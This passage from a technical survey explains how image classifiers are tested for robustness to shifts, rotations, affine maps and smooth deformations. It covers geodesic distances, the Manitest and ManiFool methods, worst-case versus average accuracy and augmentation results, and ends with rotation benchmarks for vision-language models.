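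When Rowe and colleagues scaled, rotated and shifted every picture in the CIFAR-10 test set, none of the transformed copies fell within the usual limits on pixel change, although people would give them the same labels. A change that is small by a count of pixels can also alter what people see. Sharif and colleagues altered about 4 per cent of the pixels in pictures of digits, and people then named the right digit only 3 per cent of the time.

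Pixel distance stops growing for large transformations. Nagaraj, Sankaranarayanan and Baraniuk (2011), in *A Theory for Optical flow-based Transport on Image Manifolds*, give the example of a black disc of radius $R$ sliding over a white background. The distance from the original image rises until the two discs no longer overlap, at a shift of $2R$, and then stays constant. Fawzi and Frossard describe one copy of an object that moves up slightly and another that moves and turns a long way. If neither overlaps the original, both have the same pixel distance from it, but a classifier deserves more credit for recognising the second copy.

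### Distance along the surface of transformed images

The orbit of a picture under a two-parameter family of transformations, such as shifts, forms a two-dimensional surface in the space of all images. Pixel distance is the length of the straight line between two points on this surface. If the picture shows a disc, the images along that line are double exposures in which the disc fades out at one position and fades in at the other. Geodesic distance is the length of the shortest path along the surface, and every image on that path shows a single disc at an intermediate position.

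To derive its length, let $\gamma(t)$ be a path of transformations that starts at the identity when $t = 0$ and reaches the chosen transformation when $t = 1$. During a short time $dt$ the picture changes by $\frac{d}{dt} I_{\gamma(t)}\,dt$, and the size of that change is its norm. Adding up the changes gives the length of the path:

$$L(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \left\| \frac{d}{dt} I_{\gamma(t)} \right\| dt.$$

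The geodesic distance is the smallest length that any such path can have. To compute it, write the transformation in terms of its parameters $\gamma_1, \dots, \gamma_p$. By the chain rule, the picture's rate of change is the sum of $\gamma_i'(t)\,\partial I/\partial\gamma_i$ over all parameters. Squaring the norm of this sum produces products of pairs of derivative images, which the metric matrix $G$ collects:

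$$G_{ij} = \left\langle \frac{\partial I}{\partial \gamma_i}, \frac{\partial I}{\partial \gamma_j} \right\rangle, \qquad L(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \sqrt{\gamma'(t)^T\, G_{\gamma(t)}\, \gamma'(t)}\; dt.$$

The angle brackets denote the sum of the pixel-by-pixel products of the two derivative images. For rotations alone, $G$ is a single number, the squared change in the picture per squared degree. Multiplying it by squared degrees leaves units of squared brightness, so the problem of mixed units disappears. With several parameters, the off-diagonal entries measure how much two parameters change the picture in similar ways.

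A transformation that leaves the image unchanged has length zero. For example, rotating a round blob about its centre has length zero, so two different rotations of it are at distance zero from each other. *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces* (2026) calls a measure with this property a "pseudometric". A distance of zero is reasonable for a robustness test, since the model receives the same image both times.

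### A blob that moves sideways

Take a soft round blob of width $s$, with brightness $I(x) = \exp(-|x|^2/2s^2)$, and shift it by $a$ pixels. Its squared norm is $\|I\|^2 = \pi s^2$. The squared norm of its derivative with respect to a shift in any direction is $\pi/2$, wherever the blob is, because moving the blob does not alter its shape. The matrix $G$ is thus $\pi/2$ times the identity matrix, and the shortest path is a straight slide of length $a\sqrt{\pi/2}$. Dividing by $\|I\|$ gives the normalised geodesic distance:

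$$\frac{a\sqrt{\pi/2}}{s\sqrt{\pi}} = \frac{a}{s\sqrt{2}}.$$

The pixel distance follows from the overlap between the blob and its shifted copy, $\langle I, I_a\rangle = \pi s^2 \exp(-a^2/4s^2)$. After the same normalisation it is

$$\sqrt{2\left(1 - e^{-a^2/4s^2}\right)}.$$

For a blob of width 3 the two measures compare as follows.

| Shift in pixels | Geodesic distance | Pixel distance |
|---|---|---|
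| 1 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.41 | 1.12 |
| 12 | 2.83 | 1.40 |
| 24 | 5.66 | 1.41 |

The geodesic and pixel distances nearly agree for small shifts, where the surface formed by the transformed images is almost flat. For larger shifts, the geodesic distance keeps growing in proportion to the shift, while the pixel distance levels off at $\sqrt{2}$. The geodesic distance also depends on the image. A blob twice as wide has to shift twice as far to produce the same geodesic distance.

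The derivation assumes that the picture changes smoothly, and sharp edges violate this. Nagaraj and colleagues point out that the pixel distance between a sharp-edged picture and its shifted copy grows with the square root of the shift. If we divide a shift into $n$ equal steps, each step covers $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the original pixel distance, so the steps add up to $\sqrt{n}$ times that distance. This sum grows without limit as $n$ increases, so the path has infinite length.

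On a pixel grid, bilinear interpolation spreads each edge over a pixel, making the length finite but dependent on resolution. Moving a crisp white bar $w$ pixels wide sideways by $a$ pixels on a black background gives a normalised length of $a\sqrt{2/w}$. Doubling the resolution doubles both $a$ and $w$, so the same movement in the same scene has a normalised length 1.41 times as large. Lengths are therefore hard to compare across images of different resolution. Nagaraj and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring the motion that carries one image to the other instead of the change in brightness, which is close to how testers limit the size of a smooth deformation.

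### Manitest

Fawzi and Frossard's method, Manitest, explores the transformations outward from the identity, in order of geodesic distance, until the label changes. It uses an existing algorithm known as fast marching:

1. Lay a grid over the parameters. The spacing in their experiments was half a pixel for shifts, 9 degrees for rotations and 0.1 for the enlargement factor.
2. Give the identity a distance of 0 and every other grid point a provisional distance of infinity.
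3. Choose the point with the smallest provisional distance and make that distance final.
4. Transform the image by that point's parameters and run the classifier. If the label differs from the original one, stop. The distance divided by $\|I\|$ is the image's score.
5. If the label is the same, recalculate the provisional distances of the neighbouring points, with $G$ supplying the length of the extra step, and return to step 3.

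Distances become final in increasing order, so the first failure is also the nearest one on the grid. This is much like finding the shortest route on a road map, except that a route may also cut between grid points. The explored region grows as a circle for the round blob, but extends further up and down than sideways for an upright bar, because a vertical shift changes only the bar's ends.

The classifier's overall score is the average over many images, and a higher score means more invariance. Fawzi and Frossard acknowledge that convergence to the exact distance is guaranteed only if $G$ weights every direction equally, but they found the estimates accurate in practice on a fine grid. Three quarters of the shifts on a half-pixel grid involve interpolation, which blurs the image, so a score partly reflects sensitivity to blur.

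The MNIST experiment used four classifiers: a linear support vector machine, which weighs the pixels directly; a kernel version, which compares the image with stored examples; a small convolutional network; and a scattering transform, which applies fixed filters instead of learned ones.

| | Linear | Kernel | Convolutional | Scattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error (per cent) | 8.4 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
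| Score, shifts | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Score, rotation and enlargement | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Score, all of these combined | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The convolutional network and the scattering transform make almost the same number of errors, but changing the scattering transform's label takes a shift about a quarter larger in geodesic distance. Training also affects robustness. When Fawzi and Frossard added randomly transformed digits to the training set, the kernel machine's score rose by about half and passed that of the convolutional network, which was trained without them.

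Convolutional networks with one, two and three layers had errors of 35.6, 25.0 and 22.7 per cent on CIFAR-10. Invariance to all three families of transformations rose with each layer. The third layer reduced the error by only 2.3 points but raised the invariance score sharply.

Scores were much lower on photographs than on MNIST, and Fawzi and Frossard infer that invariance is harder to achieve on photographs. The normalisation may explain part of the gap. Photographs are bright nearly everywhere, whereas digits have a black background, so $\|I\|$ is larger for photographs and the same change in the picture gives a lower score. The example images support their inference without relying on the score, because a viewer could hardly tell the transformed picture from the original for photographs with an average score or below.

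### ManiFool

Manitest becomes too slow as parameters are added. With 20 values per parameter, a grid has 400 points for two parameters and 64 million for the six parameters of an affine map. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) replaces the exhaustive exploration with ManiFool, a directed search that needs the network's gradients.

Let $f$ be the network's score for the current label minus its score for a rival label. The gradient $\nabla f$ gives the effect on $f$ of changing each pixel, but few combinations of pixel changes amount to a shift or a rotation. ManiFool therefore projects the gradient onto the surface of transformed images. If the columns of a matrix $J$ are the derivative images $\partial I/\partial\gamma_i$, the direction of the next step is

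$$u = -(J^T J)^{-1} J^T \nabla f.$$

The product $J^T J$ is the metric matrix $G$ again, so the more a parameter changes the image, the smaller its step. The algorithm converts $u$ into a member of the group, transforms the image, and repeats until the label changes. It does this for several of the most likely rival labels and keeps the result with the smallest distance. It estimates each distance by dividing the direct path into short steps and adding up the pixel distances between successive images. A direct path can be longer than the geodesic, so the estimate may be too high.

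Kanbak and colleagues compared ManiFool and Manitest on 1,000 MNIST digits using this distance estimate. For shifts, ManiFool's average score was 1.68 and Manitest's was 1.54, and both took under 3 seconds per image. For shifts, rotations and enlargements combined, the scores were 1.26 and 1.25, but ManiFool took 3.1 seconds per image and Manitest took 29.5. ManiFool's higher scores mean that it did not always find the smallest transformation that fools the network, though its averages were within 10 per cent of Manitest's.

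The method was fast enough to score networks trained on ImageNet, using 5,000 photographs. Within the VGG and ResNet families, deeper networks were more invariant. Across families, neither depth nor parameter count alone determined the order. ResNet-18 was less invariant than the shallower VGG-16, and VGG-16 was less invariant than ResNet-50 despite having more parameters. A second test measured how often random transformations of a fixed geodesic distance changed the label. It ranked the networks somewhat differently, with ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 withstanding random transformations better than the VGG networks did.

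ManiFool's images are also useful for training. Kanbak and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 for one more epoch, replacing each picture with an affine copy that had changed the network's prediction. Its score rose from 1.13 to 1.78. An extra epoch with random transformations of similar geodesic size raised it to 1.55, and one with the ordinary pictures gave 1.10. Training on ManiFool's images reduced test accuracy by 0.6 per cent.

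### Reading a geodesic score

Engstrom and colleagues reasonably object that geodesic scores are harder to interpret than limits in degrees and pixels. By the formula for the crisp bar, a score of 1.7 corresponds to a sideways shift of about 2 pixels if the bar is 3 pixels wide and about 4 pixels if it is 12 pixels wide. A customer cannot tell from a score of 1.7 whether a document reader will handle a page scanned at a 10-degree tilt.

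Limits in degrees and pixels don't establish whether a given rotation is larger than a given shift, and a search for the smallest transformation that causes a failure requires that comparison. Both algorithms also return the transformation they found, so a tester can report its angle and shift next to the score. I would use degrees and pixels to define a test range that users understand, and geodesic distance to compare models on the same images.

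Comparing networks on the same images matters because their ranking can change from one collection to another. Paschali, Simson and colleagues (2019) scored three networks on two medical collections in *Data Augmentation with Manifold Exploring Geometric Transformations for Increased Performance and Robustness*. On photographs of skin lesions, Inception scored 3.39, VGG 2.66 and ResNet 2.13. On mammograms, ResNet came first with 1.51, and the other two both scored 1.24.

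Engstrom and colleagues also doubt that following gradients leads to the smallest transformation that causes an error. In their experiments, gradient-guided searches often stopped at a rotation or shift that did not fool the model, even when an exhaustive grid search found one that did. ManiFool's close agreement with Manitest on MNIST addresses this doubt only for digits and small networks, so ManiFool's ImageNet scores are better read as upper estimates of how much transformation those networks tolerate.

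The geodesic distance still adds up pixel differences, though only small ones. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) notes that such a distance shares the limits of pixel distance, and that using an ordinary classifier's features instead introduces that classifier's weaknesses.

Distances in a network's features can still be informative about the network itself. In *Geodesics of learned representations*, Hénaff and Simoncelli (2015) generated the shortest path between two versions of an image, as measured by a leading classifier's features. If the network handled rotation simply, the path would show the object turning gradually. The paths did not show this kind of gradual change for shifts, rotations or enlargements until they modified the network.

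The size of a transformation can also be measured by whether people notice it. Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024), in *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*, asked five observers to pick the distorted image from a pair, 1,500 times in all, and set the threshold of visibility where they were right 75 per cent of the time. They calculated the rotation, shift, enlargement or change in the colour of the light at which each of six image-distance measures crossed that threshold, and compared these values with the smallest changes people notice. None of the six, which included four deep networks, matched people on every kind of change. Even a measure that did would only show where a transformation becomes visible, and a useful classifier must also tolerate many rotations that people notice immediately.

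## Tests with shifts, rotations and affine maps

Most testers fix a range in degrees and pixels, transform labelled images within it and measure the model's accuracy, rather than looking for the smallest transformation that causes an error. Accuracy can be measured on typical transformations or only on the most damaging one for each image, and the same model can score very differently on the two.

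### Average and worst-case accuracy

Average accuracy is the share of correct answers when the tester draws transformations at random from the test range. For each image, let $p$ be the fraction of the range on which the model gets it wrong. Average accuracy is then the mean of $1-p$ over all images. Worst-case accuracy is the share of images that the model gets right throughout the range, which are those with $p = 0$.

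Suppose one model misclassifies 5 per cent of images at every rotation angle and classifies the rest correctly at every angle. Its average and worst-case accuracy are both 95 per cent. A second model misclassifies every image at 5 per cent of the angles and classifies it correctly at the others. Its average accuracy is also 95 per cent, but its worst-case accuracy is zero.

Real systems lie in between. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' shift test, trying eight shifts revealed far more changed answers than any single shift did.

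Average accuracy suits an app that sorts holiday photographs, as long as real photographs tilt about as much as the random copies. Worst-case accuracy matters when someone can choose the angle, for example to get a banned picture past a filter. It also matters when a camera sees the same object at many angles in a row and one wrong answer can cause harm.

### Searching the test range

Angles and shifts vary continuously, so nobody can try them all. Testers use four methods:

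- A random draw applies one transformation to each image. Over many images it estimates average accuracy.
- Worst of $k$ applies $k$ random transformations to each image and keeps the one on which the model does worst.
- A grid search tries every combination of evenly spaced angles and shifts.
- Gradient ascent starts at a random angle and shift and calculates how a small change in each would affect the loss, a number that is high when the network's output fits the correct label badly. It then moves a little in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats.

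Gradient ascent needs access to the inside of the network, whereas the other methods need only its outputs.

Random draws easily miss small regions where the model fails. If the model fails on 10 per cent of the range for some image, at least one of ten draws finds a failure with probability $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65 per cent. If it fails on 1 per cent, the probability is about 10 per cent. A grid covers the range more evenly but can miss a failure between two of its points. Since any search can miss failures, the accuracy it measures is an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy.

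### The experiments of Engstrom and colleagues

Engstrom and colleagues compared all four methods on convolutional networks of the late 2010s, using a small network for MNIST and ResNets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to roughly 10 per cent of the picture's size, or 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet. The grid had 775 combinations of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles. Gradient ascent took 200 steps per picture. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for networks with ordinary training.

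| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched pictures | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random draw | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst of 10 | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Grid of 775 | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

On CIFAR-10, a random transformation reduced the network's correct answers by about a third, and the grid search found an error for nearly every image. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 47.8% with the worst of ten random draws to 31.4% with the grid, because the network misclassifies some images in only a small part of the range, which ten draws often miss. The ImageNet grid is coarse, with neighbouring shifts 12 pixels apart. Azulay and Weiss showed that a one-pixel shift can change a network's answer, so a finer grid would probably have found more errors.

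Rotations reduced accuracy more than shifts did. On ImageNet, accuracy under the grid search was 60 per cent with shifts alone and 45 per cent with rotations alone. On MNIST it was 90 per cent with shifts, 71 per cent with rotations and 26 per cent with both combined. More than a third of the MNIST digits therefore failed only when both rotated and shifted, and testing the two separately would miss these failures.

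Engstrom and colleagues plotted the angles that fool a network on 50 random ImageNet pictures and found scattered patches rather than a single interval. A network can fail at one angle, recover at a larger one and fail again further on, so testing only the two ends of a range shows little about the angles between them.

### Why gradient ascent fails

Gradient ascent, the standard tool for finding harmful pixel noise, did no better than a single random draw at finding harmful rotations and shifts on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, even with 200 steps and full access to the network.

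Engstrom and colleagues explained this by plotting the loss against the angle and the horizontal shift. With pixel noise, ascents from different starting points tend to reach similarly high losses. With rotations and shifts, the plots had many separate peaks, most of them low, and an ascent stops at whichever one is nearby. MNIST had fewer peaks but wide flat areas, where the gradient gives no useful direction. The small number of parameters probably makes this worse, because an attacker who can change thousands of pixels will usually find some direction that still raises the loss, while one who can only rotate and shift the image has just three parameters to adjust: the angle and the two shifts.

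High accuracy on rotations found by gradient-guided search is weak evidence of robustness. When the transformation has only three parameters, such as a rotation angle and horizontal and vertical shifts, a grid search is feasible and far more reliable.

### Do the black corners cause the errors?

Rotating a picture cuts off its corners and leaves black triangles, and either could confuse a network. To test the effect of the lost corners, Engstrom and colleagues trained networks on pictures placed on a black canvas large enough to keep the whole picture in view. The grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 15.4 per cent on ImageNet, so the lost corners cannot explain the failures.

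Filling the triangles with mirrored content did not help either. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's worst-case accuracy was 5.4 per cent with mirrored triangles and 8.1 per cent with black ones.

The filling did matter for networks trained on rotated pictures. A network trained with black corners had a worst-case accuracy of 60 per cent on black corners and 41 per cent on mirrored ones. Training with mirrored corners gave 54 per cent on mirrored corners and 41 per cent on black ones. Some of what each network learned was therefore specific to the artificial border, so a high score with one filling may overstate how well a network handles tilted photographs. Mixing the two fillings during training gave 57 per cent on black corners and 53 per cent on mirrored ones.

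### Training against rotations and shifts

The obvious remedy is augmentation, which means training on randomly transformed copies of the pictures. Ordinary training already includes a mild form of it, because it crops pictures at random positions, and a moved crop is a shift. Engstrom and colleagues compared four kinds of training, with these percentages of correct answers:

| Training | CIFAR-10, untouched | CIFAR-10, grid | ImageNet, untouched | ImageNet, random draw | ImageNet, grid |
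|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without random crops | 90.3 | 1.9 | 70.8 | 59.1 | 16.5 |
| Ordinary | 92.6 | 2.8 | 76.0 | 63.4 | 31.4 |
| Random rotations and shifts | 90.0 | 58.9 | 66.0 | 68.6 | 32.9 |
| Worst of 10 | 91.3 | 69.2 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 52.8 |

Training with random rotations and shifts raised worst-case accuracy on MNIST from 26 to 96 per cent and helped greatly on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it raised average accuracy by five points but worst-case accuracy by only 1.5, and accuracy on untransformed images fell by ten points. A tester who measured only average accuracy would have reported a clear gain in robustness. The ImageNet network did slightly better on transformed images than on upright ones, presumably because it had rarely seen an exactly upright image during training.

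Worst-of-10 training draws ten transformations of each picture, runs the network on all ten and trains on the one with the highest loss. It took about six times as long as ordinary training. On ImageNet it raised worst-case accuracy by 21 percentage points without reducing accuracy on untransformed pictures.

Voting at test time improved robustness further. The network labels several copies of the picture, each randomly rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5 per cent, and returns the most common label. Combined with worst-of-10 training, voting brought worst-case accuracy to 56 per cent on ImageNet and, with a slightly wider training range, to 82 per cent on CIFAR-10. Without such training, voting can reduce accuracy, since the network is less accurate on the rotated and shifted copies. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the ordinary network's accuracy on untouched pictures from 93 to 80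 per cent.

### Robustness to pixel noise is a separate property

Adversarial training makes a network robust to pixel noise by training it on the most damaging noise within a set limit. Engstrom and colleagues ran their grid of rotations and shifts on networks trained this way. On MNIST, worst-case accuracy was 1.2 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10 it was 6.0 per cent, compared with 2.8 per cent for the ordinary network, but accuracy on untouched pictures was only 80 per cent. The low worst-case accuracy is unsurprising, since even a slight rotation changes pixels far more than the usual noise limits allow, and the training never covered such pictures. Combining noise and rotation lowered accuracy by roughly the sum of their separate effects.

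Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *You can't have it all*, argue for the stronger claim that improving one kind of robustness makes the other worse. They measured the rate of invariance, the share of images whose predicted label stays the same after a random transformation. Unlike average accuracy, it also counts images whose predicted label is wrong but unchanged.

One study trained networks on progressively larger rotations, up to the full circle. On CIFAR-10 and other collections, the rate of invariance rose with the training range while robustness to pixel noise fell. For the network trained on the full circle, the share of labels that stayed the same under noise dropped by more than half when each colour value could change by only 2 steps out of 255. Conversely, networks trained against stronger noise kept fewer of their labels under random rotations and shifts. Networks with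 built-in rotation equivariance also became less robust to noise when trained on larger rotations.

Kamath and colleagues also give a proof in a simplified model of image data. Each image has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, one strong feature that equals the label with probability $\pi$, and $d$ weak features. Weak feature $t$ is random, with mean $2c_t y/\sqrt{d}$ and variance 1, where each $c_t$ is a fixed sign, $+1$ or $-1$. A transformation shifts the weak features cyclically by a multiple of $m$ places and leaves the strong feature unchanged. A classifier that multiplies each weak feature by its sign $c_t$ and adds up the results is right at least 97 per cent of the time. After a transformation, the signs no longer match the features, and the classifier is right at most 85 per cent of the time.

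Now suppose a classifier is right with probability at least $1-\eta$ under every change of up to $4/\sqrt{d}$ per feature, which is enough to reverse the mean of every weak feature. The theorem then limits its accuracy under random transformations to

$$1 - \frac{m}{d}\left(1 - \frac{\eta\,\pi}{1-\pi}\right).$$

This limit would be about ½, no better than guessing, if $\pi$ were near ½, $\eta$ near 0 and $m = d/2$, but these values cannot occur together. The condition on $\eta$ includes unchanged images, so the classifier's accuracy on them is at least $1-\eta$. The proof also shows that this accuracy is at most $\eta\pi/(1-\pi)$. Both bounds can hold only if $\eta \ge 1-\pi$, so when $\pi$ is near ½, any classifier must be wrong about half the time under the permitted changes.

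The model also contains a classifier with both kinds of robustness. If $\pi$ is 0.95 and $d$ is above 16, a classifier that reads only the strong feature is right 95 per cent of the time under every permitted change and every transformation. It loses some accuracy on untouched images because it ignores the weak features. The theorem therefore doesn't establish a conflict between the two kinds of robustness, and the evidence for one comes from the experiments.

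The experiments are consistent across several image datasets, but they leave room for doubt. In Engstrom and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, random transformations reduced the noise-robust network's accuracy from 80 to 58 per cent and the ordinary network's from 93 to 61. The noise-robust network kept a larger proportion of its accuracy, at least for rotations of up to 30 degrees. Kamath and colleagues trained a network on shifts and then on noise, and the gains from the first stage disappeared. A network may simply lose what it learned earlier if later training does not repeat it, so training on both at once would be a fairer test of whether a trade-off is unavoidable.

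### Affine maps and homographies

Affine maps and homographies have too many parameters for a grid, the same problem that slowed Manitest, so tests with them usually report average accuracy on randomly transformed pictures.

Kim, Kaba and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Data Transformations via Diffusion Sampling*, tested a ResNet-18 that classified 99.4 per cent of upright MNIST digits correctly. Its accuracy was 55.5 per cent on digits transformed by affine maps and 88.0 per cent on digits transformed by homographies. Every affine map is also a homography, but the two test sets used different ranges of transformations, and the affine set evidently contained stronger distortions. Scores like these therefore describe a network's performance on one test range, not on a whole family of transformations.

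Kim and colleagues mainly wanted to correct the picture before classifying it. Their method searches for a transformation that makes the picture look like the training data, applies it, and then classifies the result. To judge how typical a picture looks, they used either a separate model of handwritten digits or the classifier's confidence. Confidence varied with the rotation angle as jaggedly as the loss that made gradient ascent fail for Engstrom and colleagues. Kim and colleagues smoothed the confidence by averaging it over random nearby transformations, starting with a wide range and gradually narrowing it.

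With the separate digit model, this repair raised accuracy to 97.0 per cent for affine maps and 97.4 per cent for homographies, compared with 86.4 and 89.7 per cent for the earlier method FoCal. With the classifier's own confidence, it reached only 82.6 and 89.8 per cent. Some competing searches gave lower accuracy than no repair. One of them, guided by the digit model, reduced accuracy under affine maps from 55.5 to 46.0 per cent.

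Schmidt and colleagues take a related approach, adding a small network that estimates the rotation, scale and shear of the input image and undoes them. A plain vision transformer had 98.9 per cent accuracy on upright digits and 53.0 per cent on rotated ones. Adding the network raised accuracy on rotated digits to 96.1 per cent but lowered it on upright digits by about two points.

Their second test used photographs of moths taken from above, where any orientation is natural. They sheared each picture at random, then copied it at many rotations and at sizes down to 75 per cent. They describe the result as a set of complete orbits under a finite group. That can be true of the rotations, but the sizes are only a range chosen for testing. A finite set of scalings is not a group unless it contains only the identity, because shrinking a picture repeatedly never returns it to its original size.

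A standard transformer classified 90.2 per cent of the transformed pictures of European moths correctly. Augmentation raised this to 95.1 per cent, and the best version of the added network raised it to 96.5. On a harder collection from Ecuador, with only 1,445 pictures across 675 classes, the figures were 61.7, 70.7 and 72.8 per cent. Augmentation supplied most of the gain in both cases.

Ordinary photographs are harder than digits, and recent networks still lose accuracy on them. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, tested two convolutional networks on transformed ImageNet pictures:

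| | Untouched | Moved crop | Rotation | Affine | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 72.6 | 67.7 | 77.8 | 75.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.8 | 78.1 | 75.4 | 80.0 | 78.9 |

The main text does not give the ranges, so the figures can be used to compare the two networks but not to show that rotation is harder than shear in general. Jiao and colleagues also trained networks to rely on the same parts of an object before and after a transformation. This raised accuracy on transformed pictures by an average of about half a point for ResNet-50 and a third of a point for ConvNeXt-B, though ConvNeXt-B became slightly worse on rotations and moved crops. The preprint still contains drafting notes, and it claims similar gains for a vision transformer but cites a table that does not include those results.

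### Vision-language models

In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) tested eight vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text. The models described charts from scientific papers, and the researchers kept the task the same and changed only the picture. An automated judge compared each description with one written by experts, on a scale where 100 means no errors. Rotating the chart lowered GPT-5.2's score from 91.6 to 70.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 90.2 to 72.0. All eight models lost between 15 and 22 points. Adding noise barely changed most models' scores.

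Some of that loss may come from the scoring. Rotating a bar chart by 90 degrees makes its upright bars horizontal, so an accurate description of the rotated chart could be marked wrong when compared with the expert's description of the original. This effect cannot explain the omissions and wrong labels that the judge also recorded.

Other recent benchmarks test whether a model can recognise the rotation itself. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) showed models two pictures and asked whether the second could be a rotation of the first. Half of the pairs were true rotations and half came from different originals, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

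| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 99.5 | 92.7 |
| Sketches of objects | 92.3 | 86.5 |
| Printed English letters | 74.3 | 89.3 |
| Handwritten English letters | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| Characters from 50 scripts | 75.6 | 76.9 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models depend on familiar content and lack a general understanding of geometry. The gap between photographs and characters only partly supports this. Two different photographs usually differ in colour and texture, so a model can reject a false pair without considering shape. The tests also used different angles, with quarter and half turns for photographs and sketches and rotations of 10 to 90 degrees for characters. Familiarity does not explain the differences among characters, since both models did worse on handwritten English than on the 50 scripts, many of which are rare.

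Most errors were rejections of true rotations. For printed letters, GPT-5.2 accepted only 53 per cent of the true pairs and correctly rejected 95 per cent of the false ones. Adding two worked examples to the prompt sharply raised its acceptance of true pairs for some scripts. In Malayalam, acceptance rose from 34 to 85 per cent, while correct rejections fell only from 94 to 91 per cent. At least part of the original failure therefore came from how the model interpreted the question or from a bias towards answering no.

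A model can fail this test and still be perfectly robust in the usual sense, which only requires its label to stay constant along an orbit. The pair test requires the model to decide whether two pictures lie on the same orbit, so it must distinguish between two photographs of dogs even though both have the label "dog". When Qiu and colleagues had six models name the object in the same rotated photographs, choosing from seven options, all six were right every time. One of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 50.3 per cent on the pair test with those photographs. The naming score is the relevant one for a customer who needs a model to name objects at any angle.

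To name the angle of rotation, a model must identify a picture's position on its orbit, information that an invariant output cannot contain. In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) asked models which of four angles a photograph had been rotated by: 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees anticlockwise. On a set of 50 photographs, people were right 97 to 99 per cent of the time at each angle. GPT-5 was right on all the upright photographs, 81 per cent of the upside-down ones, and 41 and 59 per cent of those turned by 90 and 270 degrees. After further training on 1,000 other pictures, a smaller model recognised upside-down pictures better, but its scores at 90 and 270 degrees oscillated, one rising as the other fell.

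A voting method based on the group structure worked better. Niu and colleagues turned each picture by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, had the model name the angle of each version, subtracted the known extra turn from each answer and took the majority. One version is always upright and another upside down, and the model handles these cases well, so its correct answers tend to decide the vote. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 21 to 86 per cent at 270 degrees and from 65 to 88 per cent at 90 degrees. The method needs four runs per picture and a short, known list of possible angles, so it would take a lot of computation for arbitrary tilts.

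Models also struggle to judge how far an object has rotated. In *Rotated, but How Far? (2026)*, nine open models detected a rotation 84.2 per cent of the time on average, but averaged only 37.1 and 39.2 per cent on two tests of how far the object had rotated. Guessing would score 33.3 per cent on these tests, and people scored 93.3 and 88.9 per cent. Predicting the result of a rotation can be harder still. *Readable Yet Unpredictable (2026)* tested whether models could predict what a printed string would look like after a half-turn. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, got at most 1.75 per cent right across five wordings of the question, and none when the prompt explained that a half-turn reverses the order of the characters and turns each one upside down.

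## Tests with smooth deformations

Shifts, rotations and affine maps move every part of a picture by one rule with a few parameters. A smooth deformation can move each part differently, as when a printed page curls. Testers care about smooth deformations partly because changes of viewpoint can in theory produce any diffeomorphism of a picture. A tester has to choose which deformations to generate and make sure they don't fold the picture over itself.

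### Displacement fields and folds

A displacement field $\tau$ attaches an arrow $\tau(x)$ to each point $x$ of the new image. The new image takes its brightness at $x$ from the place where the arrow starts:

$$I_\tau(x) = I(x - \tau(x)).$$

A constant displacement field shifts the whole image. A smoothly varying field bends it, but smoothness alone does not make the map a diffeomorphism. For example, on a single row of pixels, the field $\tau(x) = a\sin(2\pi x/L)$ moves content left and right by up to $a$ pixels in waves $L$ pixels long. For the map to be invertible, the source position $x - \tau(x)$ must keep increasing from left to right. Its slope is $1 - (2\pi a/L)\cos(2\pi x/L)$, which stays positive everywhere only if $a < L/(2\pi)$. The limit is 5.1 pixels for a wave 32 pixels long and 1.3 pixels for a wave 8 pixels long. Above the limit, the source position decreases over part of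 each wave, so a piece of the scene appears three times, with the middle copy mirrored.

In the plane, the Jacobian determinant replaces the slope. Let $\nabla\tau$ be the two-by-two matrix of the rates of change of $\tau$. The map from $x$ to $x - \tau(x)$ has the determinant

$$\left(1 - \frac{\partial \tau_1}{\partial x_1}\right)\left(1 - \frac{\partial \tau_2}{\partial x_2}\right) - \frac{\partial \tau_1}{\partial x_2}\,\frac{\partial \tau_2}{\partial x_1}.$$

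The Jacobian determinant gives the area of the original image that fills one unit of area in the deformed image. A value of ½ means the content has doubled in area, and a negative value means it is locally mirrored, as it is inside a fold. If the determinant is positive everywhere and the border of the image stays in place, the deformation is invertible.

Theorists usually prefer a simpler condition that guarantees this. Let $|\nabla\tau(x)|$ be the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector, and suppose it never exceeds some $k < 1$. The displacements at two points then differ by at most $k$ times the distance between the points. If $x$ and $y$ take their brightness from the same place, then $x - y = \tau(x) - \tau(y)$, so the distance between them is at most $k$ times itself. Since $k < 1$, that distance must be zero, so $x = y$. *Group Invariant Scattering* (Mallat, 2011)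 uses this condition, with a stricter limit of ½ in its main theorems.

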